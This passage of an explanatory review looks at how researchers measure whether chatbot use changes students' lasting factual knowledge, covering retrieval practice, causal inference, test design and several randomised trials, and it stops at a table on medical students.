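# Measuring the Long-Run Effect of Chatbot Use on Students' Factual Knowledge

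## What would it mean for chatbots to change what students know?

AI chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. Students in most countries now use them for schoolwork, including to understand a difficult chapter, check an answer or produce a whole essay. Researchers in psychology, economics and education are trying to find out whether students who do this for years end up knowing more or less than they otherwise would. Much of the worry is about general-purpose chatbots, which give a direct answer when asked. Developers and teachers have also made AI tutors, which are chatbots instructed to teach, usually by offering hints and questions before answers.

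Factual knowledge is the true things a student can recall or recognise, such as that the French Revolution began in 1789 or that the chemical symbol for sodium is Na. Conceptual understanding is a grasp of how such facts relate, which a student shows by explaining why something happens or by handling a case that no lesson covered. A skill is the ability to do something, such as factoring a quadratic. A belief is anything the student takes to be true, correct or not, so a student who confidently dates the start of the Revolution to 1799 has a false belief rather than knowledge. School exams test a mix of all four, and chatbot use could affect one without affecting the others. A student could forget most of the dates in a history course and still explain why the monarchy fell, though probably not very well, since an explanation requires some facts.

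Researchers infer what a student knows from an unaided test, taken without a chatbot or other help. Assisted performance, or how well the student does with a chatbot, can be high even when knowledge is low. The delay before the test also matters because the question is about lasting knowledge. Retention here means what a student can still recall or use at least a day later.

### The comparison nobody can observe

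A student who has spent three years of schooling with chatbots scores K₁ on an unaided test. If she had spent the same three years without chatbots, she would have scored K₀ on the same test on the same day. The effect of the chatbots on her knowledge is K₁ − K₀. Only K₁ can be observed, because she lives through only one version of those years. Statisticians call K₁ and K₀ potential outcomes, and they call the impossibility of observing both the fundamental problem of causal inference.

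The obvious substitute is to compare students who use chatbots with students who do not. That difference has two parts:

(average K₁ of users − average K₀ of users) + (average K₀ of users − average K₀ of non-users)

The difference in average scores between chatbot users and non-users is the effect of chatbots on users plus the gap that would have existed anyway, because the two groups differ in motivation, income, prior grades and much else. Suppose users average 62 points and non-users 66, but users would have averaged 60 without chatbots. Chatbots then raised users' scores by 2 points, even though users score 4 points lower than non-users.

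"Without chatbots" must also be defined. A student with no chatbot might read the textbook, search the web, copy from a friend or skip the assignment, and K₀ depends on which of these the student does.

### Four routes from use to knowledge

Chatbots could lower knowledge by reducing retrieval practice, which is pulling information out of memory. A student who has a chatbot write a homework paragraph on photosynthesis misses the retrieval practice of writing it from memory. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, argue that offloading to AI can hinder people from acquiring skills and let existing skills decay, depending on how they use it. They also consider whether basic cognitive abilities might be less affected than skills.

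*Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) provides the classic evidence that retrieval matters. In its first experiment, 120 undergraduates read two passages of about 260 words, one on the sun and one on sea otters, for seven minutes each. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down what they could remember of the other, for seven minutes each and with no feedback. Students took the final test five minutes, two days or a week later, with a different group at each delay. Scores are the share of each passage's 30 ideas that students recalled.

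| Delay before final test | Passage they reread | Passage they recalled once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread the material remembered more after five minutes than students who used the other method, but less after two days. A researcher who had tested them only after five minutes would have wrongly recommended rereading.

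A second experiment, with 180 students, compared more rereading with more recall practice. One group read a passage about 14 times over four study periods. Another read it three or four times in a single period, then tried to recall it three times. After a week, the recall group remembered 61% and the rereaders 40%. This comparison is less clean than the first experiment's because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period five, so the task took the recall group 35 minutes and the rereaders 20. Although they remembered less, the rereaders had been more confident. When asked how well they would remember the passage in a week, they averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for the recall group, so students may not notice this kind of loss.

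*The Direct Testing Effect Is Pervasive in Action Memory* (Kubik, Jönsson and colleagues, 2018) describes one explanation for why rereading can lead to better recall soon after study, but retrieval to better recall later. Rereading strengthens every item a little, while retrieval without feedback greatly strengthens the items a student recalls and leaves the rest unchanged. Soon after study, the small boost keeps most reread items above the threshold for recall. As all memories fade, the reread items fall below it together, while the strongly reinforced ones stay above it. There are rival explanations, and Kubik and colleagues say the evidence does not clearly favour any of them. The timing of the flip also varies. In their first two experiments, on short phrases such as "light a candle", retrieval slowed forgetting but gave no advantage after a week. An advantage appeared only in a third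 experiment, which used different phrases for the early and late tests and waited two weeks.

None of these students used a chatbot. How much retrieval a chatbot displaces depends on how much the homework required, and a student who used to copy from the textbook was already doing little. A student can also ask a chatbot to quiz her, which adds retrieval.

Explanation and feedback from chatbots could instead increase what students know. A chatbot can explain a point at any hour, at the student's level, as many times as she asks, which few schools can match. But more feedback does not guarantee more knowledge. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes a trial in which university teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback. Their students handed in better revisions but did not do significantly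 better on a later test.

Chatbots also change how long students study. If a chatbot halves the time an assignment takes, the student may spend the time saved on more study or on something else. An experiment at a large US public university gives some reason to worry. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) quotes the experiment's abstract, which reports that access to an AI tutor lowered both final grades and participation on the course website among sections of the same course. To explain the two declines, the researchers suggest that the tutor may displace existing learning activities, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

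The last way chatbots could change what students know is by giving them wrong answers. A student who learns a false date from a chatbot may be worse off than one who never learned a date, because she will answer confidently and has no reason to check. Both students would get the question wrong on an ordinary exam, so their scores would not distinguish them. The causal effect depends on how accurate the chatbot is compared with the source it replaced. An error-prone chatbot can still improve a student's beliefs if the alternative was rumour or a guess, and the effect will shift as the models change.

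### The earlier argument about search engines

Psychologists have had much of this debate before. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments on how people remember information when they expect a computer to store it. In some, students typed trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Students who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more of them afterward than students who expected it to save them. People tended to remember where a saved statement was stored rather than what it said.

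In the first of the four experiments, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", and Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign that not knowing an answer brings the internet to mind.

Two later experiments did not reproduce this colour-naming result. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 as part of a project on 21 social science studies. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as failed, with a p-value of 0.45 for all the data together. If there were no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 45% of the time. Sparrow objected that the design differed from hers. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop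 effect"*, redesigned the task to address her objections and tested 117 people. In the 89 he analysed, the data were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. He also pointed out that the original main result came from only four of the words, with no stated reason for the choice.

This task measures how slowly people name colours, not whether they forget, so the result does not refute the whole idea, although journalists have sometimes reported that it does. The recall experiments have replicated more successfully. McGill's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* recounts that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reproduced the saved-versus-erased difference in 2021, but only when a practice round had first shown people that saving worked. It is odd that the later participants needed this round when Sparrow's had none, but the condition makes sense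 because people stop memorising when they trust that the information will stay saved.

Other experiments come closer to schoolwork. Jill Barshay's KQED article *Recent studies on the "Google effect" add to evidence* describes five in which some participants searched for a web page and others received the same text directly. The searchers learned less but were at least as confident. It is hard to say whether chatbot users would also learn less. They too rely on an outside source, but they get the text without searching for it, much like the participants who did better. In another study Barshay describes, people who attempted a programming task before searching outperformed those who searched immediately. In a follow-up, four out of five preferred to search first.

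Offloading can also have benefits. Experimenters have found that saving one file before studying a second improves memory for the second. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) mentions a similar hope that delegating some mental work to AI leaves students more room to explore ideas.

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate overall effect. Because the pool mixes recall with other outcomes, such as people's confidence in their own minds, physiological measurements and search habits, the overall effect is a poor measure of how much people forgot. Pearson (2025), in *Are the Internet and AI affecting our memory?*, a news feature in *Nature*, reported researchers' view that digital tools can impair particular memory tasks but that there is no convincing evidence of broader harm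 to memory. That seems a fair reading, but it is not wholly reassuring for schools, because a student with a good memory still won't know the periodic table if she never learned it.

### Estimating the missing score

In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets a chatbot. This makes the two groups alike on average, including in their K₀, so the second bracket in the expression above is zero apart from chance differences. The difference in average scores therefore estimates the effect.

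The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered a tool, whether or not the student uses it. If only half the students offered a chatbot ever open it, and the offer doesn't affect the rest, an intention-to-treat effect of 2 points means an average effect of 4 points for those who opened it. A school deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the effect of the offer, while a student deciding whether to use the chatbot needs to know the effect of using it.

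Tests have different scales, so researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The US experiment that Bartanen discusses randomised access to the AI tutor among 2,379 undergraduates and found that it lowered grades by 0.37 SD. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Access also lowered participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. Rigorous trials in schooling find average effects close to zero, so 0.2 SD would be a good result there. The convention that Gong and Yang cite, which calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, is therefore a poor guide to schooling.

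An experiment that randomly kept half a country's children away from chatbots for a decade is unlikely, but researchers can instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. If average scores fall from 500 to 494 in schools where students take up chatbots and rise from 480 to 486 in schools where they do not, the estimated effect is −6 minus 6, or −12 points. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without chatbots, scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved together in earlier years, but they cannot test the assumption itself because they cannot observe how the exposed schools would have scored without chatbots. If those schools also lost their best teachers that year, the −12 would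 include the effect of that loss.

### One student, or all of them

All of this assumes that schools stay the same, but they have started to change. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then announced a proctored final, with supervision that would prevent outside help or probably catch it. Many students dropped the course rather than take the final, and the average fell to 49%. The drop does not measure lost learning, because the exams differed and so did the students who took them. But a supervised exam changes what everyone in the course has to study, including students who never used a chatbot.

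Teachers' own use can also affect such students. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye that gave secondary teachers an AI tool for their work. Nobody told the students about the tool, yet their motivation fell. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they dropped among students of the lower-performing teachers.

The effect of one student's chatbot use, with everything else held constant, can differ from the effect of chatbots on a population, and can even have the opposite sign. For example, using a chatbot might reduce each student's knowledge, but schools might respond to chatbots by bringing back supervised exams, leading all students to study harder. A trial that randomly assigns half of a class to use a chatbot doesn't measure the effect of the exams, because both halves have the same teacher and take the same exams.

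The length of the studies also matters. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the March predecessor of the Stanford review, noted that some of the research consisted of a single 20-minute experiment. By November the reviewers had 52 papers with strong causal designs, and where they report that gains lasted, the follow-up came three days to a week later. One of the longest trials ran through a five-month Python course in Taiwan, but every student had the same AI tutor and only the order of the practice problems differed, so it cannot show what five months without a chatbot would have done. A non-randomized study in one Chinese county covers 30 months.

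The short length of trials would matter less if researchers knew how to extrapolate from their results to longer periods. Suppose a year of chatbot use lowers students' factual knowledge by 0.05 SD, too little for most trials to detect. If the losses add up because each year's lessons build on the last, the total loss after twelve years of school would be 0.6 SD. If students relearn the missing facts whenever a later course needs them, the total might stay near 0.05 SD. The results of a trial lasting a few weeks would be consistent with either outcome.

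## Which test scores show that a student has learned something?

Running a study for longer doesn't help if the final test measures something other than knowledge. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave computer science students three beginners' programming tasks in C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the rest searched the web without AI. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code they handed in, against 69% for the others. On a memory test straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Researchers using only one of these measures would have concluded that ChatGPT helps students if they had marked the code, or harms them if they had tested memory.

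### With or without the chatbot

The code scores measure assisted performance, which is often what an employer cares about, but they mislead when people treat them as evidence of learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) describe learning as a lasting change that students can show on their own. They object to a well-known meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which Deng and colleagues reported that ChatGPT raised academic performance by about 0.7 standard deviations.

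*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examines the 63 comparisons behind that figure. In 14 of them, the researchers did not measure learning directly and often relied on students' own impressions. In seven more, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one of these, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. For one other comparison, the paper did not make clear whether or how learning was assessed. That left 41 comparisons with a true measure of learning, and even this count may be too high, because many papers are vague. *The Wrong Test* (2026) cites a tally by Deng and colleagues, in which 33 of 51 studies did not report whether students could use ChatGPT in the assessment. A similar meta-analysis by Wang and Fan included eight comparisons with the same flaw. Its journal retracted it in April 2026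 because discrepancies had undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis.

An unaided test shows what students have learned only if someone enforces the rules. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They chose by lottery which students could use AI. All the students then took a five-question test without help. The AI group did better, but it also broke the test rules more often, even with proctors in the room. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of its lead.

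Homework marks were never perfect evidence of learning, since students could copy from each other, but chatbots let them get answers without a classmate's help. A mark on unsupervised work no longer shows that the student did it, even where the rules allow chatbots. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of data from a Chinese county to estimate that six months of AI use raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought the students were improving. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) argues that the main problem is validity, meaning whether a mark still measures what it is supposed to measure, rather than cheating. If a school compares this year's homework marks with those from 2021, part of the difference may come from work done by chatbots.

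Course grades have the same weakness to the extent that they count unsupervised work. Some instructors also grade on a curve, which fixes the average no matter how much the class knows. An independent exam with the same questions for everyone avoids both problems, but its scores may take longer to show a change. In the Chinese data, scores on monthly exams written by the schools' own teachers reached their full decline within six months, while scores on the provincial entrance exams, which cover years of work, took about two years. A study that ended after six months would have found a much smaller loss on the entrance exams.

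### When students take the test

An immediate test measures what students took in from a lesson, including what they will soon forget. It can therefore favour a method that is worse for long-term retention, as it favoured rereading in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), students who used ChatGPT or Google for simple knowledge tasks initially had an advantage over students with an electronic textbook, but it had disappeared three weeks later. A delayed test is closer to what schools care about, though during a long delay students may have other lessons or drop out of the study.

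Most students revise for a test they know about, so an announced test measures the original study plus the revision. A student who learned little the first time can catch up the night before and get a normal score, but only by studying for extra hours. A surprise test largely removes this effect. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again a week later without warning, and only 5% had looked up anything about the topic in between. Real exams are announced, however, so a loss on a surprise test may be larger than the loss a school would see in its results. Students may also make little effort on a surprise test if the result doesn't affect them, which is one reason to reward correct answers, as Contractor and Reyes did with lottery tickets.

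### What the questions ask, and who writes them

On a recall question the student produces an answer, and on a recognition question she picks it from a list. Recognition questions detect memories too weak for recall, but students can also get them right by guessing. On a test with four options per question, a student who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%, because she gets a quarter of the remaining 60% right by luck. A student who knows 60% will score about 70%, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point difference in scores.

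Transfer questions ask students to apply what they know to a new problem. They are the best check on understanding, but a poor measure of factual knowledge, because a clever student can sometimes reason to the answer without knowing a relevant fact. The type of question can change which group scores higher. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, the groups ended up level on simple knowledge tasks, but the control group had the highest later scores on synthesising, evaluating and creating tasks.

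Researchers often write their own tests so that they can ask about exactly what the students studied, which makes effects look larger. Suppose a study method helps students answer an extra 20% of the questions on one chapter only. Their scores rise by 20 percentage points on a test of that chapter, but by only 2 on a standardised exam that covers ten chapters equally. Both results are correct, but the first does not predict the gain on the exam. A narrow test magnifies losses in the same way, so the problem affects studies that find chatbots harmful as well as those that find them helpful.

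A worse problem arises when only one group practises on questions like those in the test. Lawson and colleagues found six comparisons in which only the ChatGPT group had this advantage, and 28 in which the papers did not give enough detail to tell.

It is unclear how much the choice of test has distorted research on chatbots. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), another meta-analysis, found that effects did not differ significantly between types of measurement tool. In a Nigerian trial that Contractor and Reyes summarise, students who practised English with a chatbot made similar gains on the trial's own English test (0.24 SD) and the school's regular exam (0.21 SD).

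Asking students how much they learned is easier than giving any of these tests, but much less reliable, because self-ratings can miss both gains and losses. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment at Middlebury, the AI group scored higher than the control group on the immediate test but rated its own knowledge no higher. In the Turkish maths trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam, but PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that they felt they had learned as much as their peers.

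### Weaker learning or faster forgetting

If students who used a chatbot know less after six weeks, they may have learned less to begin with, or they may have learned as much and forgotten it faster. Students who learned less need better study sessions, while students who forgot faster might only need more review.

An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell. Two groups study the same chapter, one with a chatbot and one with only a textbook. On day 0 the chatbot group scores 80 and the textbook group 70. Over every 15 days, the chatbot group keeps 80% of its score and the textbook group keeps 90%. By day 45, three such periods have passed:

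Chatbot group: 80 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41

Textbook group: 70 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 51

The chatbot group led by 10 points on day 0 and trails by 10 on day 45, having lost its lead around day 17.

A researcher who tested only on day 45 would see that the chatbot group scored 41 and the textbook group scored 51, but could not explain the gap. The chatbot group would also have scored 41 if it had started at 56 and forgotten at the same rate as the textbook group.

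A test on day 0 does not show how much students have learned, because it also counts material they will forget within a day or two, such as phrases they have just read on the screen. Perhaps 24 of the chatbot group's 80 points came from such material, and the other 56 faded at the normal rate. The group would again score 80 on day 0 and 41 on day 45. Only another delayed test, here on day 15, distinguishes the two cases.

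| Day | Textbook group | Chatbot group, if it forgets everything faster | Chatbot group, if 24 points were short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 15 | 63 | 64 | 50 |
| 45 | 51 | 41 | 41 |

Between day 15 and day 45, the textbook group keeps 81% of its score. A chatbot group that forgets everything faster keeps only 64%, but one that learned less of lasting value also keeps 81%. Researchers therefore need at least two delayed tests to distinguish these cases, and preferably an immediate test too. They should also use different questions each time, or test different students, because taking a test is retrieval practice, which slows forgetting.

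Few experiments on chatbots meet this standard. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, predicted that students who studied with ChatGPT would forget faster. On a surprise test after 45 days, they scored 57.5%, against 68.5% for students who had used traditional methods. The trial included a baseline assessment but no test right after the learning period, so the lower score could equally reflect weaker learning or faster forgetting.

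Bergh and Vassar's study of programmers offers a better clue. On a second memory test after 48 hours, the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the others scored 52%. The gap was 13 points, compared with 12 on the immediate test, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had forgotten. This suggests that the ChatGPT group learned less to begin with, rather than forgot it faster. But the analysis included only 55 students, too few to detect a small difference in forgetting, and a larger difference could still emerge after the two days the study covered.

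Repeated testing is feasible over a whole course. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning*, tested basketball students before an eight-week unit, at its end, and 14 days later without any feedback. By the end of the unit, students who received AI-written feedback improved their free-throw accuracy by 6.7 percentage points more than students with ordinary coaching, and their advantage was still 6.1 points at the last test. The study measured a physical skill rather than factual knowledge, but a similar timetable with one more delayed test would suit a history course.

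### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Researchers can report the same difference in test scores in three units. In Contractor and Reyes' study, the control group averaged 56.3% on the immediate test, and AI access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points. This is a gain of 13% relative to the control group's average, or 0.28 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of the control group's scores was about 26 points.

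A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. It had shrunk by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SD, because the spread of scores had also fallen, to about 19 points. The spread probably fell in part because the second test had ten questions instead of five, and luck affects scores less on a longer test. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

Percentages are the easiest unit to misread, because a percentage fall depends on how many easy questions the test includes. Suppose one group averages 30 marks and another 25, which is 17% lower. If the examiner adds questions worth 20 marks that every student answers correctly, the averages become 50 and 45, and the difference shrinks to 10%. The students' knowledge hasn't changed, and neither has the gap in standard deviations.

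Three studies of AI report falls of nearly the same percentage:

| Study | Fall as % of comparison average | One SD as % of that average | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (maths exam) | 17% | 89% | 0.19 |
| Barcaui (surprise test) | 16% | 24% | 0.68 |
| Strömberg and colleagues (monthly exams) | 20% | 14% | 1.4 |

The fall in SD is the percentage fall divided by the spread as a percentage. Scores on the Turkish exam varied so much that a 17% fall moved the typical student only a little way down the ranking. The Chinese averages lay close together, so a slightly larger percentage fall was about seven times as large in SD. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with the company's study mode scored roughly 15% higher on a microeconomics exam, but it doesn't give the spread, so we can't tell whether the effect was small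 or very large. It would be 0.17 SD with the Turkish spread but 1.1 SD with the Chinese one.

Effects in standard deviations are also hard to compare when the SDs come from different kinds of scores. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares the Chinese fall of 1.4 SD with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria. But the Chinese figure uses each student's average over seven to nine subjects. Strong and weak subjects partly cancel out in that average, so students differ less on it than they do in any one subject. Strömberg and colleagues say that this roughly halves the SD. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the Chinese fall would be about 0.7 SD, which is still very large but a little more than twice the Nigerian gain.

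### Does it matter what students know unaided?

Some people would object to testing students without chatbots, because an adult who needs the boiling point of ethanol will usually have a chatbot at hand. They would say that schools should test what people can do with the tools they will have, which is why many schools allow calculators. Memorising also takes time that students could spend on harder work. Even Yan and colleagues, who warn against mistaking assisted performance for learning, accept that offloading mental work can free working memory, the limited capacity people have for holding things in mind. The objection grows stronger as chatbots become more accurate.

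Facts are more useful in memory than on a phone. A reader who does not know what a constitutional monarchy is can look it up, but after four or five such interruptions in a chapter on the French Revolution, she will have lost track of the chapter's argument. A familiar fact also takes up less working memory than one she has just looked up. Reasoning depends on remembered facts too, since a student is unlikely to notice that two facts conflict if she knows neither. What she knows may also affect what she can learn next. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that exam scores in the Chinese county fell gradually because students who outsourced their homework were less able to absorb later lessons, though their data do not isolate that cause.

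Bastani and colleagues argue that people's own skills matter most in fields where AI makes mistakes and experts must check its output. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*, Hamsa Bastani adds that people who use these tools as a crutch may never build the skills to use them well. Fluent answers make the problem worse. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, an interview study of trainee science teachers, warns that time pressure may also lead people to check less carefully.

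The reply is more convincing for connected knowledge than for isolated facts. A student loses little by having to look up the boiling point of ethanol, and she can usually catch an error by checking a second source. But she won't notice that a chatbot's account of the Revolution has left out the food shortages unless she already knows about them. Researchers could test how much prior knowledge matters by giving a chatbot to students who know a lot about a topic and to students of similar ability who know little. If both groups then read, reasoned and spotted errors equally well, the objection would be correct for that topic.

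OpenAI makes a milder criticism, that short-term test scores are too narrow a measure of how AI affects learners. It still plans to measure recall, along with persistence, motivation and other outcomes, over time.

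## What do students remember days or weeks after studying with a chatbot?

Barcaui found that students who had studied with ChatGPT knew less after 45 days than students who had studied without it. Contractor and Reyes found that students who could use AI knew slightly more after a week than students who could not. Both studies were randomised trials, but Barcaui's students chose how long to study, while Contractor and Reyes gave everyone 35 minutes. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

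### A loss after 45 days

Barcaui recruited 120 business students at a large Brazilian university and gave them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked. The other half could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search but no chatbots, although nobody checked whether they obeyed. About six weeks later, the students came to a session without knowing its purpose and took a 20-question multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85.

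Only 85 of the 120 students took that test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. The similar numbers are mildly reassuring, but different kinds of student may have dropped out of each group. If weak students missed the test in one group and busy students missed it in the other, the averages would no longer be comparable.

The gap Barcaui found also seems too large to come from how students prepared, because each student prepared one topic but the questions covered all the topics evenly. If there were ten topics with two questions each, a student who forgot everything about her own topic would lose only two questions, or one point out of ten, which is less than the gap. Students gave their talks to groups of eight to ten classmates, so they probably learned something about other topics by listening, but that learning would have depended little on how they prepared their own. According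 to another passage in the paper, every student studied all the topics, which would make the result easier to believe.

The ChatGPT group reported studying for 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8. After adjusting for this difference, Barcaui still found a gap of 0.65 points and concluded that shorter study time did not fully explain the harm from ChatGPT. I would not rely much on this adjustment.

The method compares the groups at about 4.5 hours, which was a long time for a ChatGPT user but a short time for a student in the traditional group, so it may be comparing keen students with less keen ones. The results also fit poorly with the method's assumption that an extra hour has the same effect in both groups. Adjusting the traditional group's time down by 1.3 hours lowered its average by 0.35 points, while adjusting the ChatGPT group's time up by 1.3 hours raised its average by only 0.10.

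### A small gain after a week

Contractor and Reyes largely removed the difference in study time. Both groups spent an average of about 33 of the 35 minutes they had for reading and writing an essay. Around 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. Attrition can hardly have mattered, because 205 of the 211 students came back a week later.

After a week, the AI group's lead had shrunk from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, and the evidence that any gain lasted that long is only suggestive (p = 0.068). In a July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported a 5.1-point lead after a week and wrote that about 76% of the immediate gain had persisted. The October revision's estimates imply 54%, though both versions show the AI group still ahead. The students and tests were the same, so the estimates must differ because of how the researchers handled the data.

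Graders also rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, though the July version had found only a slight improvement. The higher ratings partly reflect the chatbot's writing, since a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the group's text as AI-generated. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay on the same topic without help. This tested whether students could build an argument from what they remembered, which the ten multiple-choice questions could not. The AI group's essays were 0.24 SD better overall, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083). The clearest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples.

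AI access also changed how students spent their 33 minutes. Writing took up about 48% of the AI group's time, compared with 53% in the control group, and most of the difference went to reading and searching. So the chatbot did some of the drafting, and students used the time saved to find out more about the topic. At home, they might have stopped working sooner instead. Contractor and Reyes note that the lab offered few competing uses of time, and they do not claim that widespread AI use would raise learning overall.

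A research assistant read students' chat logs to see whether the way they used AI mattered. A week after studying, students who had mainly asked for explanations scored 0.24 SD above the control group, and students who had the chatbot do the work scored 0.24 SD below it. But the second figure comes from only six or seven students, and students in both groups chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may reflect what kind of students they were. Classifying the students also required judgement. In July, 32% of AI users were counted as having the chatbot do the work, but in October only 9% were, with another 27% in a mixed category.

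### Chatbots against notes and practice questions

School pupils did worse with a chatbot than with a notepad. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) tested 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot.) Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil studied one passage with only a chatbot. For the other, some pupils only took notes and the rest had both a chatbot and a notepad. Three days later they took a surprise test. The researchers analysed the 344 pupils who met criteria such as completing both sessions.

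| What the test measured | Chatbot alone v notes alone | Chatbot alone v chatbot with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the passage (out of 20) | 8.8 v 10.8 | 9.0 v 9.7 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 v 4.9 | 3.8 v 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 v 5.4 | 4.3 v 4.2 |

Taking notes helped pupils remember about two more facts out of 20. Taking notes while using the chatbot helped much less and made no clear difference to free recall, possibly because pupils had to divide the same few minutes between two activities.

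These results do not show that the chatbot harmed learning, because no group of pupils only read the passage. The chatbot might have been better than reading alone and still worse than taking notes, which is a well-tested study method. The pupils also had more practice with notes. About half often or always took them when reading for school, while only about 15% used chatbots that often. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than students have now.

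Of the pupils who tried both methods, 42% preferred the chatbot, which was the worse method, and 27% preferred notes. On average, they also rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text. The Middlebury students who had studied without AI also overestimated its benefit. They guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their score on the later test, more than six times the effect that Contractor and Reyes estimated. Those who had been free to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to their estimate.

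In a larger experiment, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, had 572 participants study an unfamiliar topic with web browsing only, with AI, or with AI and guidance on using it. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Participants who had studied with AI attempted fewer practice questions but, on average, scored about as well as those who had only browsed the web. AI may have made up for the missing practice by teaching them in another way, but the average alone cannot confirm this.

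Women with high grades seemed to gain most from guided AI, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Participants who pasted practice questions into the chatbot completed more of them but did worse on the exam. Franco and colleagues mention no delay between studying and the exam, so their result shows how much students learned rather than how much they retained.

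*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two small trials at Komazawa University in Tokyo that tested students 14 days after they practised a task. In one, 50 students practised essay writing with or without a Google chatbot, then later wrote an essay unaided. The chatbot group scored 6.50 and the control group 6.23, but the uncertainty range for the difference ran from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. In the other, 65 students practised writing references for a bibliography. The chatbot group later scored 5.98 and the control group 7.54, a large and statistically clear loss. The paper suggests that strict rules make a task tedious and so tempt students to leave it to the chatbot. That is plausible, but the trials took place seven months apart with different students, which may also explain the different results. Formatting a reference is also closer to a skill than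 to factual knowledge.

### Medical students

Most studies of retention in medical students are small or lack a fair comparison, although these students should be good subjects for such research because they have to memorise so much.

*ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 33 first-year students at Georgetown University. The students had 15 minutes to answer ten questions using ChatGPT, the web without AI, or course materials. A week later they answered the same questions without help.

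| Source allowed in the first quiz | First quiz (out of 10) | Same quiz unaided, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Web without AI | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Course materials | 6.6 | 4.4 |

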